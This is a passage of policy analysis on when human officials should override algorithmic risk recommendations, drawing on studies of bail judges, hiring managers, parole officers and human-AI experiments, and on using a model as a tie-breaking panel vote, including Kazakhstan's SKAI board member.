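Commissioners whose overrides are correct 45 percent of the time find the model's mistakes at more than twice the rate they would by choosing cases at random. They still make the decisions worse, because most of their overrides are wrong. Experienced people can therefore notice things the model misses and still override it too often.

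A more accurate model is harder to improve on. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and commissioners override it 200 times. Even if they caught all 50 mistakes, they would also reverse 150 correct recommendations, and accuracy would fall from 95 to 85 percent. Overrides must lower accuracy whenever people override a model more than twice as often as it is wrong. A board can check for this without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

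The 50 percent standard changes if one mistake is worse than the other. If the board counts an arrest as three times as bad as a needless denial, releasing people against a recommendation to deny helps only if more than 75 percent of those recommendations were wrong. Denying people against a recommendation to release helps if more than 25 percent were wrong.

The board will struggle to apply the test to its own records, because it can't observe how the cases it denied against advice would have turned out if it had granted them (the selective labels problem).

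### Comparing bail judges with their algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10 percent did better. The more detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main result.

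The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system rated each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

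The law in this city allowed judges to consider only those two risks, which Angelova and colleagues together call misconduct. Unlike Virginia's sentencing judges, these bail judges had no other lawful aim, so misconduct is a fair measure of how well they chose.

Judges differ in how many people they are willing to release. A strict judge will override many recommendations to release, and a lenient judge will override many recommendations to detain, even if neither has any information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores.

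A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different cut-off will match the algorithm's decisions exactly. Any other judge in effect swaps people, jailing someone from the lowest 80 and releasing someone from the highest 20. The swap is an improvement if the person released is less likely to miss court or commit a crime than the person jailed. Because the number of people in jail stays the same, the researchers don't have to decide how many needless detentions are as bad as one crime.

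That leaves the missing outcomes of the low scorers whom the judge jailed. The researchers fill the gap in three steps:

1. Judges worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place.
2. For everyone with a score below some cut-off, a judge who released the whole group would reveal its true misconduct rate. If no judge did, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge released, fit a line and extend it to 100 percent. If misconduct is 15 percent for judges who release 80 percent of the group and 14.5 percent for those who release 90 percent, the line reaches 14 percent at full release.
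3. They repeat this for a series of cut-offs, which gives them the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they need.

This result depends mostly on random assignment. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues calculate that automatic decisions at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year, including missed court dates. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 91 percent when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 95 percent when they replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model.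 It was at least 87 percent when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst cases for everyone beyond that.

Their estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than a lottery releasing the same number of people is much less secure. Its standard error is 14 points, and it depends on another estimate, that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The rate among those the judges did release was 15.9 percent. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9 percent for those they jailed, which is hard to believe because they jailed high scorers far more often than low scorers. If the 14.7 percent estimate is too low by one of its own standard errors, the rate for jailed defendants rises to about 15 percent, and the judges as a group did about as well as the lottery.

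These judges also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the written report. They usually decided from it before the video hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Lowe and Marsh spend two hours with Carter, so they may have more private information to add, but they also have more opportunity to be misled by his manner.

### What separates the better judges

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group could therefore include a judge with an 85 percent probability of doing worse, but on average it lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm. The low-skill group raised it by 3.5 points.

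The groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at the same risk scores. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The two groups also treated the recorded facts alike. The researchers trained a model on each group's past releases to predict its decisions, using only facts available to the algorithm. Following either model would have led to almost the same amount of misconduct, slightly more than following the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. So when they departed from their usual patterns, the high-skill judges were mostly responding to useful information, while the low-skill judges were mostly adding noise.

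Some of that noise was visible in how low-skill judges treated defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state. They were harder on these defendants, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also became stricter after handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. Release rates soon returned to normal, and the stricter decisions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate among those released.

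In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the high-skill group said they gave more weight to mental health, drug abuse and defendants' finances, and less to race. They were also more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision prevents misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from choosing the right people to release.

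Public pressure seems to change how often judges override recommendations without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain as the vote approached, then returned to their usual behavior afterward, while misconduct by defendants barely changed. This supports the idea that judges use recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame.

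### Hiring, retail and lending

Firms can measure their results more easily than courts can, but they also can't observe how the people they did not hire would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* covers 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Adopting the test made new workers stay about 25 percent longer, so it contained useful information and at least some managers used it.

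Hoffman, Kahn and Li then measured how often each of 445 managers went against the test. They counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number possible. For example, if five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and green is the higher rating, a manager who hires two yellows makes ten exceptions, the maximum, because each yellow is hired over five greens. A manager who hires one of each makes four exceptions, for a rate of 40 percent. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

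Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner. In the firms that recorded output per hour, these workers were also no more productive, so the managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher output. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bail, because nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The researchers also had no data on job offers. A manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have preferred yellows, and a workplace that good applicants avoid may also lose its workers sooner. Comparing managers at the same location removes part of this problem.

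Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested overrides more directly at a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. For the same product, the experiment randomly assigned some stores to follow the tool and others to follow the merchant. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining products. One plausible reason is that new products have little sales history for a model to learn from, so merchants' knowledge is more useful.

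The retailer could apply this result by letting its merchants override the tool only for newer products, which wouldn't require ranking the merchants. Similarly, a parole board could allow more overrides for types of prisoner that are rare in the model's training data.

Discretion also helped in a randomised lending experiment reported in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020). Lenders using a machine-generated credit model got better results when they could adjust its recommendation with a slider. The slider let them change a number by degrees rather than reverse a decision, so a small error of judgement had a small effect.

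### Parole officers who chose closer supervision

Georgia recommends a supervision level for each parolee based on a score from 1 to 10: standard up to 5, high from 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. Parole officers can override the recommendation. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers 8,352 parolees with scores next to one of the boundaries between levels. Officers raised the supervision level for 1,254 of them and lowered it for 941.

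Parolees whose supervision level was raised by officers were less likely to be arrested within three years than those whose officers followed the recommendation, 62 percent of whom were arrested. The difference was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. Lowering the level made no statistically significant difference to arrests, which suggests that officers may have saved effort without causing more crime.

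Assamidanov and Powell describe officers as randomly assigned to parolees, but officers chose whose level to change, and the main estimates compare those people with people whose level stayed the same. The people officers moved up had served longer sentences, were about a year older and had more violent convictions, but had fewer arrests for drug and property crimes. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked people who were more likely to reoffend, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. The true benefit could also be smaller, since older people with fewer drug and property arrests may be less likely to be arrested again anyway.

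Even if the benefit is real, it may not show that the officers judged risk well. A parole officer's override changes how much supervision someone gets, and closer supervision might have reduced arrests just as much for parolees chosen at random. To test this, the state could give extra supervision to some parolees chosen by officers and to others chosen at random, then compare how much arrests fell in each group.

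### Staff who catch a faulty score

These studies mostly measure overrides while the model is working as intended. People can also protect an institution when it isn't.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score when they decide whether to open an investigation. Because of a technical fault, the system sometimes displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the family, which apparently helped them notice when a score did not fit.

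This is good evidence for keeping some power to override, but the value of that power depends on how often the model fails. Suppose overrides lower accuracy from 80 to 78 percent when the model works and raise it from 50 to 65 percent when the model is faulty. The board then loses 2 points in normal cases and gains 15 in faulty ones, so overrides improve overall accuracy if the model is faulty in more than 2/17, or about 12 percent, of cases.

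Few boards would keep using a model that failed so often, but the calculation leaves out the value of discovering the fault. If commissioners suddenly start overriding the model twice as often, the board has a reason to check the software. It can then correct every score instead of relying on commissioners to catch errors one at a time. A board that made the output binding would lose that warning unless staff had another way to report scores that looked wrong.

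### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

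People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. For tasks that involved choosing between set options, as parole decisions do, that shortfall was 0.27.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design and pool of participants for different tasks:

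| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems analyzed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain both rows of the table. It also fits the bail judges, most of whom performed worse than their algorithm and overrode it poorly.

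Combining human and algorithmic judgment doesn't always improve accuracy. In Dane County, the judge made better decisions than the risk tool would have, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the tool's output did not make the judge more accurate. Combining the two may have been easier in the bird example because people and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for designers who hope to improve overrides with a better display. But results varied greatly between experiments, many of which used online workers or students. The comparison is also demanding because it uses whichever of the person and the AI performed better, and an institution may not know which that is when it chooses a design.

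AI systems have improved a great deal since June 2023. If people keep overriding them in the same way, human involvement will lower accuracy on more tasks. This may not apply to parole, where the unpredictability of human behavior is the main limit on accuracy.

### Small adjustments

An institution that distrusts overrides may still want to allow some, because people often refuse to use a model they can't influence. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose whether to rely on an imperfect statistical model. People were considerably more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that they wanted some control rather than as much as possible.

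A small adjustment does little harm because it can change the decision only in close cases. Suppose wrongly granting parole is as bad as wrongly denying it, so the model recommends denial when the risk is above 50 percent, and commissioners override it in 100 cases for no good reason. If the prisoners all have a risk of 52 percent, 48 of the overrides will be right and 52 wrong, a net loss of four correct decisions. If they all have a risk of 80 percent, 20 will be right and 80 wrong, a net loss of 60. Commissioners who can move the score by no more than five points can override the model at 52 percent but not at 80.

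A five-point limit also blocks overrides based on very strong evidence. If a prisoner with a 10 percent risk score threatens a witness during the hearing, five points will not be enough to change the recommendation. Staff in Allegheny County could not have corrected a badly wrong score under such a limit either. According to the theory of caps, the limit should be wider when commissioners know more, but a board could also keep the narrow limit and send any larger change to a second panel.

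The experiments measured willingness to use a model in forecasting tasks with small payments. Commissioners who answer for real releases may not be satisfied with a five-point adjustment, especially if they come to see it as a token gesture.

### Override rights for people with a good record

If 10 percent of judges improve on the algorithm and 90 percent do worse, the board could let only the 10 percent override it. This would work only if the board could identify those judges and they kept outperforming the algorithm.

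There is some evidence that judges differ in how skillfully they override an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, after they allowed for statistical noise. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one percentage point above the algorithm's, based on the first half, was on average 0.69 points above it in the second. The difference between judges was therefore mostly skill rather than luck, although the 0.69 estimate has a standard error of 0.27.

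The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they generally could not reliably identify which ones, because their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise even with an average of hundreds of cases per judge.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 commissioners are good at spotting the model's mistakes, and the recommendations they override are wrong 60 percent of the time. For the other 90, the figure is 45 percent. The board reviews 50 overrides by each commissioner and grants override rights to everyone who was right more than half the time. About 9 of the good commissioners pass, but so do about 18 of the poor ones, by luck. Two-thirds of the people with override rights would therefore make the model's decisions worse. If the board reviewed 200 overrides each, all 10 good commissioners would pass, along with about 6 poor ones.

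Few commissioners will ever have 200 overrides that a board can grade. Someone who overrides the model 20 times a year would need ten years, and the board still couldn't grade the overrides that denied release. Assigning cases at random and comparing commissioners at equal release rates would solve part of the problem, but this requires a large board. A stricter pass mark would exclude more poor commissioners, but also some good ones.

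The policy would also change how commissioners behave. Those who wanted to keep their override rights might override only when they were surest, which would be useful, or they might deny parole in doubtful cases because nobody can prove a denial wrong. Prisoners would have a new reason to complain about which commissioner they were assigned, since a persuasive hearing could help Carter only if his commissioner had override rights.

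A board can learn from its best commissioners without giving them special powers. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding to the algorithm the private information that skilled judges use, and teaching other judges to focus on it. This information is easier to identify from a group of good judges than from one, because the errors in their individual records partly cancel out. If the high-skill judges are right to ask about drug abuse and mental health, the city could have its pretrial officers record both for every defendant and test whether adding them improves the score.

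## The model as a vote on a panel

A board that can't tell which commissioners deserve override rights could give the model a tie-breaking vote instead. Any two commissioners who agree can then overrule the model, but one alone can't, so the board doesn't have to rank the commissioners.

### Two commissioners and a tie-breaker

Suppose each commissioner reaches the right decision with probability *p* and the model with probability *a*, and that all three make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if both commissioners are right, which has probability *p*². It is also right if exactly one of them is, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the model's vote matches that one. So:

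P(majority right) = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*

With *p* at 0.70 and *a* at 0.80, the panel's probability of being right is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.80, or 0.826. The commissioners split in 42 percent of cases, and the model's vote decides all of those. If the board broke these ties with a coin toss instead, the panel would be right 70 percent of the time, the same as one commissioner deciding alone.

| Tie-breaker | Tie-breaker's own accuracy | Panel's accuracy |
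|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50% | 70.0% |
| Weak model | 55% | 72.1% |
| Third commissioner | 70% | 78.4% |
| Good model | 80% | 82.6% |
| Very good model | 90% | 86.8% |

This is a small example of Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the same assumptions, a panel of five commissioners would be right 83.7 percent of the time, so adding the good model to a panel of two raises accuracy almost as much as adding three people.

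In the last row, however, the panel is less accurate than the model alone. Rearranging the formula shows that the panel beats the model only if:

*a* < *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

With *p* at 0.70, the limit is about 0.845. The right-hand side is the chance that two commissioners who agree are right, so they should be able to outvote the model only if their agreement is more reliable than the model. When both vote against the 80 percent model, they are right 58 percent of the time, which passes the 50 percent test for overrides. They would fail the test against the 90 percent model because they would be right less than half the time.

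The coin is a weak comparison, because a board could treat a deadlock as a denial. If denial is the right decision in 60 percent of split cases, that rule makes the panel right 74.2 percent of the time without any model.

In *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, Levmore points out that a judge who breaks a tie is no more likely to be correct than the first judge was. Two opposed votes of equal reliability cancel out, leaving only the third opinion. Levmore concludes that most appeals should start with a single judge, adding a second only if the first wants to reverse the lower court, which would save judges' time. An existing model can add a vote at almost no expense, so the main reason to reserve its vote for ties is to limit its influence.

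### Accuracy in the split cases

The model's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy in the cases where the commissioners disagree. A second version of the formula makes this clearer, and it holds even when errors are not independent:

panel's accuracy = commissioners' average accuracy + split rate × (model's accuracy in split cases − ½)

If the model is right in only 55 percent of the split cases, the panel's accuracy is 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.05, or about 0.72, no matter how accurate the model is in the other cases.

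A gap like that is likely, because cases that divide people tend to be hard. Suppose half the board's cases are easy and half are hard. Commissioners get 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones right, and the model gets 98 and 62 percent right. The overall averages are still 70 percent for the commissioners and 80 percent for the model. But 84 percent of the splits now come from the hard cases, so the model is right in only 68 percent of the splits. The panel's accuracy falls to 75 percent, five points below the model's.

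The formula also shows that a tie-breaker can't improve accuracy much on a panel that rarely ties. If Lowe and Marsh split in eight hearings out of a hundred, a model that is right in 80 percent of those cases adds only 2.4 percentage points.

A low split rate isn't necessarily reassuring, either. Two commissioners with independent errors would split that rarely only if each was right about 96 percent of the time. If each is right only 70 percent of the time, they must be making mostly the same mistakes, and their agreed decisions are right only about 72 percent of the time. That board would do better to follow the model than to let two commissioners outvote it.

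The board can observe its split rate directly. The selective labels problem prevents it from fully observing the model's accuracy in split cases.

### A model trained on the panel's own votes

Commissioners and a model can make the same errors, for example when both rely on the same incomplete file or on the same flawed arrest records as evidence of danger. The risk is greatest when the model was trained on the votes of those same commissioners.

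Suppose commissioners share a blind spot in a fifth of cases, perhaps those involving a crime that they all wrongly associate with reoffending. Each commissioner is right only 30 percent of the time in these cases and 80 percent of the time in ordinary cases, so their overall accuracy is still 70 percent. A perfect decision-predicting model always gives the majority's decision. It is therefore right in every ordinary case and wrong in every blind-spot case, for an overall accuracy of 80 percent. The next table compares it with an outcome-predicting model that is right 80 percent of the time in both kinds of case and makes its errors independently.

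| Tie-breaker | Panel's accuracy, ordinary cases | Panel's accuracy, blind-spot cases | Panel's accuracy, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Decision-predicting model | 96% | 9% | 79% |
| Outcome-predicting model | 90% | 43% | 80% |

The decision-predicting model removes most of the noise from ordinary cases. In the blind-spot cases its vote is always wrong, so the panel is right only if both commissioners avoid the shared mistake. Replacing the model's vote with a coin flip would give those prisoners a better chance of a correct decision. A board that compared only the overall figures would find almost no difference between the two models.

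Whether the middle row describes a failure depends on what counts as an error. Laqueur and Copus count a decision as wrong if most judges would think it wrong, because they doubt that legal questions often have an objectively correct answer and appeals courts already exist to enforce the consensus view. Under that definition the majority cannot be wrong, so the decision-predicting model's vote is right by construction. The definition is reasonable for what sentence a crime deserves, but much harder to defend for whether Carter will be arrested, because later events can show that the majority was wrong.

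### How much each vote should count

When voters differ in skill and make independent errors, weighting their votes can work better than counting them equally. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived the ideal weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Each vote should count in proportion to the voter's log-odds of being right, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the side with the larger total should win.

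A commissioner who is right 70 percent of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and a model that is right 80 percent of the time gets 1.39. Two commissioners who agree have a combined weight of 1.69, so they should outvote the model, and simple majority voting is already the best rule. A model that is right 90 percent of the time gets 2.20 and should outvote both of them. The model's weight equals the two commissioners' combined weight when its accuracy is 84.5 percent, the same limit as before.

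A panel of three must therefore choose between an ordinary majority and letting the strongest voter decide. Weights are more useful if they change with the case, because they can then reflect differences in confidence that an equal vote ignores. Suppose the model is 95 percent sure of its answer in one case and 55 percent sure in another, and that these figures are accurate. Its vote should have a weight of 2.94 in the first case, enough to outweigh both commissioners together, and 0.20 in the second, enough only to break a tie.

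Weighted voting can also allow for one mistake being worse than the other. If an arrest is three times as bad as a needless denial, and the two outcomes were equally likely before anyone looked at the case, the votes for release should win only if their combined weight leads by at least ln 3, or 1.10. The 80 percent model and one commissioner lead the other commissioner by 1.39, so Carter should be released if they favour it. If only the two commissioners favour release, they lead the model by just 0.31, so he should stay in prison. The best rule is then to release a prisoner only if the model and at least one commissioner favour it, because a simple majority would release too many people.

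Weighted voting has two practical problems. The board needs to know how accurate each commissioner is, which it can rarely measure well, and the formula counts shared errors twice. When the two commissioners who split in only 8 percent of cases agree, their combined weight should be about 0.93, not 1.69. The second commissioner's agreement adds only about 0.08 to the first one's 0.85, so the model, which is 80 percent accurate, should outweigh them both.

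### Open and sealed votes

When two commissioners choose between two options, having the model vote on every case gives the same results as having it vote only on ties, as long as the commissioners vote the same way under both rules. The model's vote can't change the result when they agree, and it decides the case when they don't. Any difference in results has to come from what the commissioners know when they vote and how they discuss the case.

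If commissioners can see the model's vote first, some of them will move towards it. If each commissioner copies the model, which is 80 percent accurate, in half of all votes and decides alone as before in the rest, each commissioner's accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent. But the panel's accuracy falls from 82.6 to 80.7 percent, because the commissioners catch fewer of the model's mistakes. They outvote the model in 12 percent of the cases where it is wrong, compared with 49 percent when they can't see its vote. A board that measured only individual accuracy would conclude that showing commissioners the model's vote had helped.

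A visible vote also changes the bargaining. Once Lowe knows that the model's vote is to deny, Lowe can secure a denial without persuading Marsh, while Marsh needs Lowe's vote to secure a release. In effect, the vote has become a recommendation that takes two people to override, and whoever already agrees with it has little reason to listen to the other. If the vote is sealed until both have voted, neither knows who would win a tie, so both have a reason to argue their case.

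Blame can also distort a visible vote. Suppose the model votes to release Carter, and both commissioners privately agree but don't want to be responsible. Each might vote to deny release, expecting the other to vote with the model and free him. If both do this, Carter stays in prison even though both commissioners favoured release.

Commissioners may even have good reasons to vote against their own judgement. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that this can happen on a panel whose members all want the right result. Lowe's vote matters only when the other two votes are split. Suppose Lowe leans towards denial but sees that the 90 percent model has voted to grant. Lowe's vote to deny can change the result only if Marsh also votes to deny, and in those cases the model is right 62 percent of the time.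 Lowe should therefore vote to grant. This improves the decision, but the record now contains a vote that doesn't reflect Lowe's judgement, and a later model may learn from it.

Sealing the vote prevents the copying and much of the manoeuvring. For this to work, the board has to fix the model's output before the hearing, so that nobody can rerun the model with slightly different inputs after a deadlock. It also has to hide the score, since commissioners who know Carter's 22 percent risk and the cut-off can work out the vote. After many cases, they may learn to guess the vote even without the score.

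The board should store the sealed vote even if no one opens it. It can then compare the model with commissioners who weren't influenced by it, as the Dane County researchers did with their judge. But sealing the vote takes away the commissioners' chance to correct the model. If the file wrongly lists a violent conviction, someone who saw a surprising score might find the mistake, but a sealed vote could send Carter back to his cell before anyone noticed. A board could reduce this risk by having both commissioners check the model's inputs, but not its output, before they vote.

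On a board with an odd number of people, an equal vote and a tie-only vote differ. Three commissioners can't tie, so a tie-only model would never vote. An equal fourth vote could turn a 2–1 decision into a 2–2 deadlock, and the board would need another rule to break it.

### Reasons and responsibility

When Marsh and the model outvote Lowe, only one person on the panel supports the decision. Marsh can write reasons for it, but they won't fully explain why Carter was released, since Marsh's view prevailed only because of the model's vote. Laqueur and Copus observe that a judge can give reasons specific to the defendant, whether or not they accurately describe the judge's thinking. The justification for using a statistical model is the more abstract one that decisions are more accurate overall when people take its predictions into account.

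A board could handle this by requiring the commissioner on the winning side to sign the decision and defend it as if there had been no model. This gives the prisoner reasons to challenge and keeps a person answerable. It is also slightly artificial, because Marsh alone could not have released Carter. The decision should therefore disclose that the panel split and that the model's vote settled it. Otherwise, neither the prisoner nor a reviewing court will know that an error in the model's inputs could have changed the result.

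Prisoners may respond to the model's vote too. Laqueur and Copus describe a prisoner who correctly expects the commissioners to refuse him and would have postponed his hearing, but goes ahead after learning that an algorithm rates him as low risk. The rating is then misleading, because it comes from data on people with stronger cases. A tie-breaking vote would make going ahead more tempting, since a prisoner who knows that the model's vote is for release has to persuade only one commissioner.

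### Experiments that pool separate judgements

Most experiments on people and AI show the person the machine's answer and then measure the person's final decision. In a sealed vote, the human and the machine instead judge the case separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers.

In *Human-AI Ensembles*, Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) argue on theoretical grounds that combining separate human and algorithmic decisions can help even if neither is clearly more accurate than the other or accurate enough to use alone. The formula for the panel supports them. If two commissioners and a model are each right 70 percent of the time, using the model as an independent tie-breaker raises the panel's accuracy to 78.4 percent. The combination works because the model and the commissioners make different errors, so a board shouldn't reject a model just because it is no more accurate than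 the commissioners.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested pooling in medicine. They combined diagnoses from five large language models with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had written for 2,133 case descriptions. Groups containing both physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models or groups of models. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of error, since physicians often supplied the correct diagnosis when the models missed it.

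This is good evidence that people can add something to a model without private information, because the physicians and the models were working from written cases. But parole boards should expect a smaller gain. A diagnosis can be wrong in many ways, so two independent errors rarely coincide, and agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right. If two judges are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, they agree on the same wrong answer in 0.9 percent of cases when there are ten equally likely wrong answers, but in 9 percent when there is only one, as in a choice between grant and deny.

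The language models are also several generations old. Newer ones may be accurate enough that a simple vote with physicians would do worse than the models alone, unless the models' votes had much greater weight. Breast screening programmes have tested a machine as an extra reader on real patients, which is closer to a working panel.

### Kazakhstan's digital board member

At least one large institution has announced that an AI system has a vote on its board. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). In September 2025 the government, the fund's only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of directors. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights, based on a Kazakh language model. It can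 vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai).

Samruk-Kazyna's board decides by simple majority. The *Board of Directors and its Committees* section of the fund's annual report shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held in 2025 after its election. No more than six people took part in any of those meetings, so SKAI could have broken any three-to-three tie among the human members.

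That does not seem to have happened. In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation told reporters that each meeting had three to seven items, and that SKAI gave an opinion on each and voted for practically all of them, as did the other members (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). These remarks imply between 18 and 42 votes, nearly all on the winning side, which is almost the same record that always voting yes would have produced.

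The fund has not published any measurement of how SKAI's vote affects the board's decisions. According to its annual report, which records SKAI's attendance, the board uses AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) covers SKAI's first meeting. According to SKAI's report at that meeting, the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 percent in a year. The government also claims that SKAI's accuracy and independence significantly reduce the influence of human factors, but gives no figures to support this.

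There are reasons to doubt SKAI's independence. The fund loaded it with the board's documents and decisions going back to 2008. A language model that can consult past decisions could easily adopt the board's habits and repeat its mistakes, even if it isn't predicting those decisions. The fund also runs SKAI on computers belonging to one of its own companies, using a language model owned by a government ministry. This means the managers' own organisation operates a director that is supposed to scrutinise them independently.

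It is also unclear whether SKAI's vote has legal force. Ospanov (2025), a lawyer, points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings) to be directors. The fund relied on a separate law about itself, under which its shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this provision covers who chooses the directors but not who is eligible.

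The country's financial regulator took the same view as Ospanov. In a letter to an association of minority shareholders, it wrote that the natural-person rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director must have professional judgement and personal responsibility. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes the letter, which the association published in January 2026.

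The letter did not remove SKAI. In May 2026 the stock exchange, KASE, reported that the board had eight members, a total that includes SKAI (*Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, 2026). The fund is inconsistent about SKAI's status. According to Ospanov, it told the exchange in 2025 that SKAI was an independent director, but *Board of Directors*, from Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report, lists eight members and counts only four of them, all human, as independent directors.

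The fund treats SKAI as a full voting member, but the regulator's reading of the law implies that it can't be a member at all. This disagreement could change the outcome of a close vote. If the seven human members voted four to three for a proposal and SKAI voted against it, the result would be a four–four tie if SKAI's vote counted and approval if it didn't.

The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot, which adds a further difficulty because the law doesn't let directors delegate their duties. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether SKAI would count towards the quorum. A court could treat the person who uploads the papers or signs the ballot as exercising a director's powers on SKAI's behalf.

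Few people could bring such a case. The law lets directors challenge an unlawful board decision if they were absent or voted against it, and shareholders if the decision harms them or the company. The fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. Ospanov still advises investors who do business with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court strikes down a decision SKAI took part in.

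Kemelova reports that in December 2026 President Tokayev criticised the fund's boards of directors as ineffective and gave the government a month to prepare reforms. If SKAI keeps its seat, the fund could test whether SKAI's vote is worth having by recording it before each meeting, keeping it from the other members until they have voted, and publishing how often it differs from theirs.

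## What breast cancer screening shows about machine votes

Samruk-Kazyna has not measured what SKAI's vote adds, but researchers in breast screening have tested machine readers on tens of thousands of real cases. Many European screening programmes already decide by panel. In the first stage, called double reading, two readers, usually radiologists, each decide whether a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) is suspicious enough to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, another reader or a small group settles the case through arbitration or a consensus discussion.

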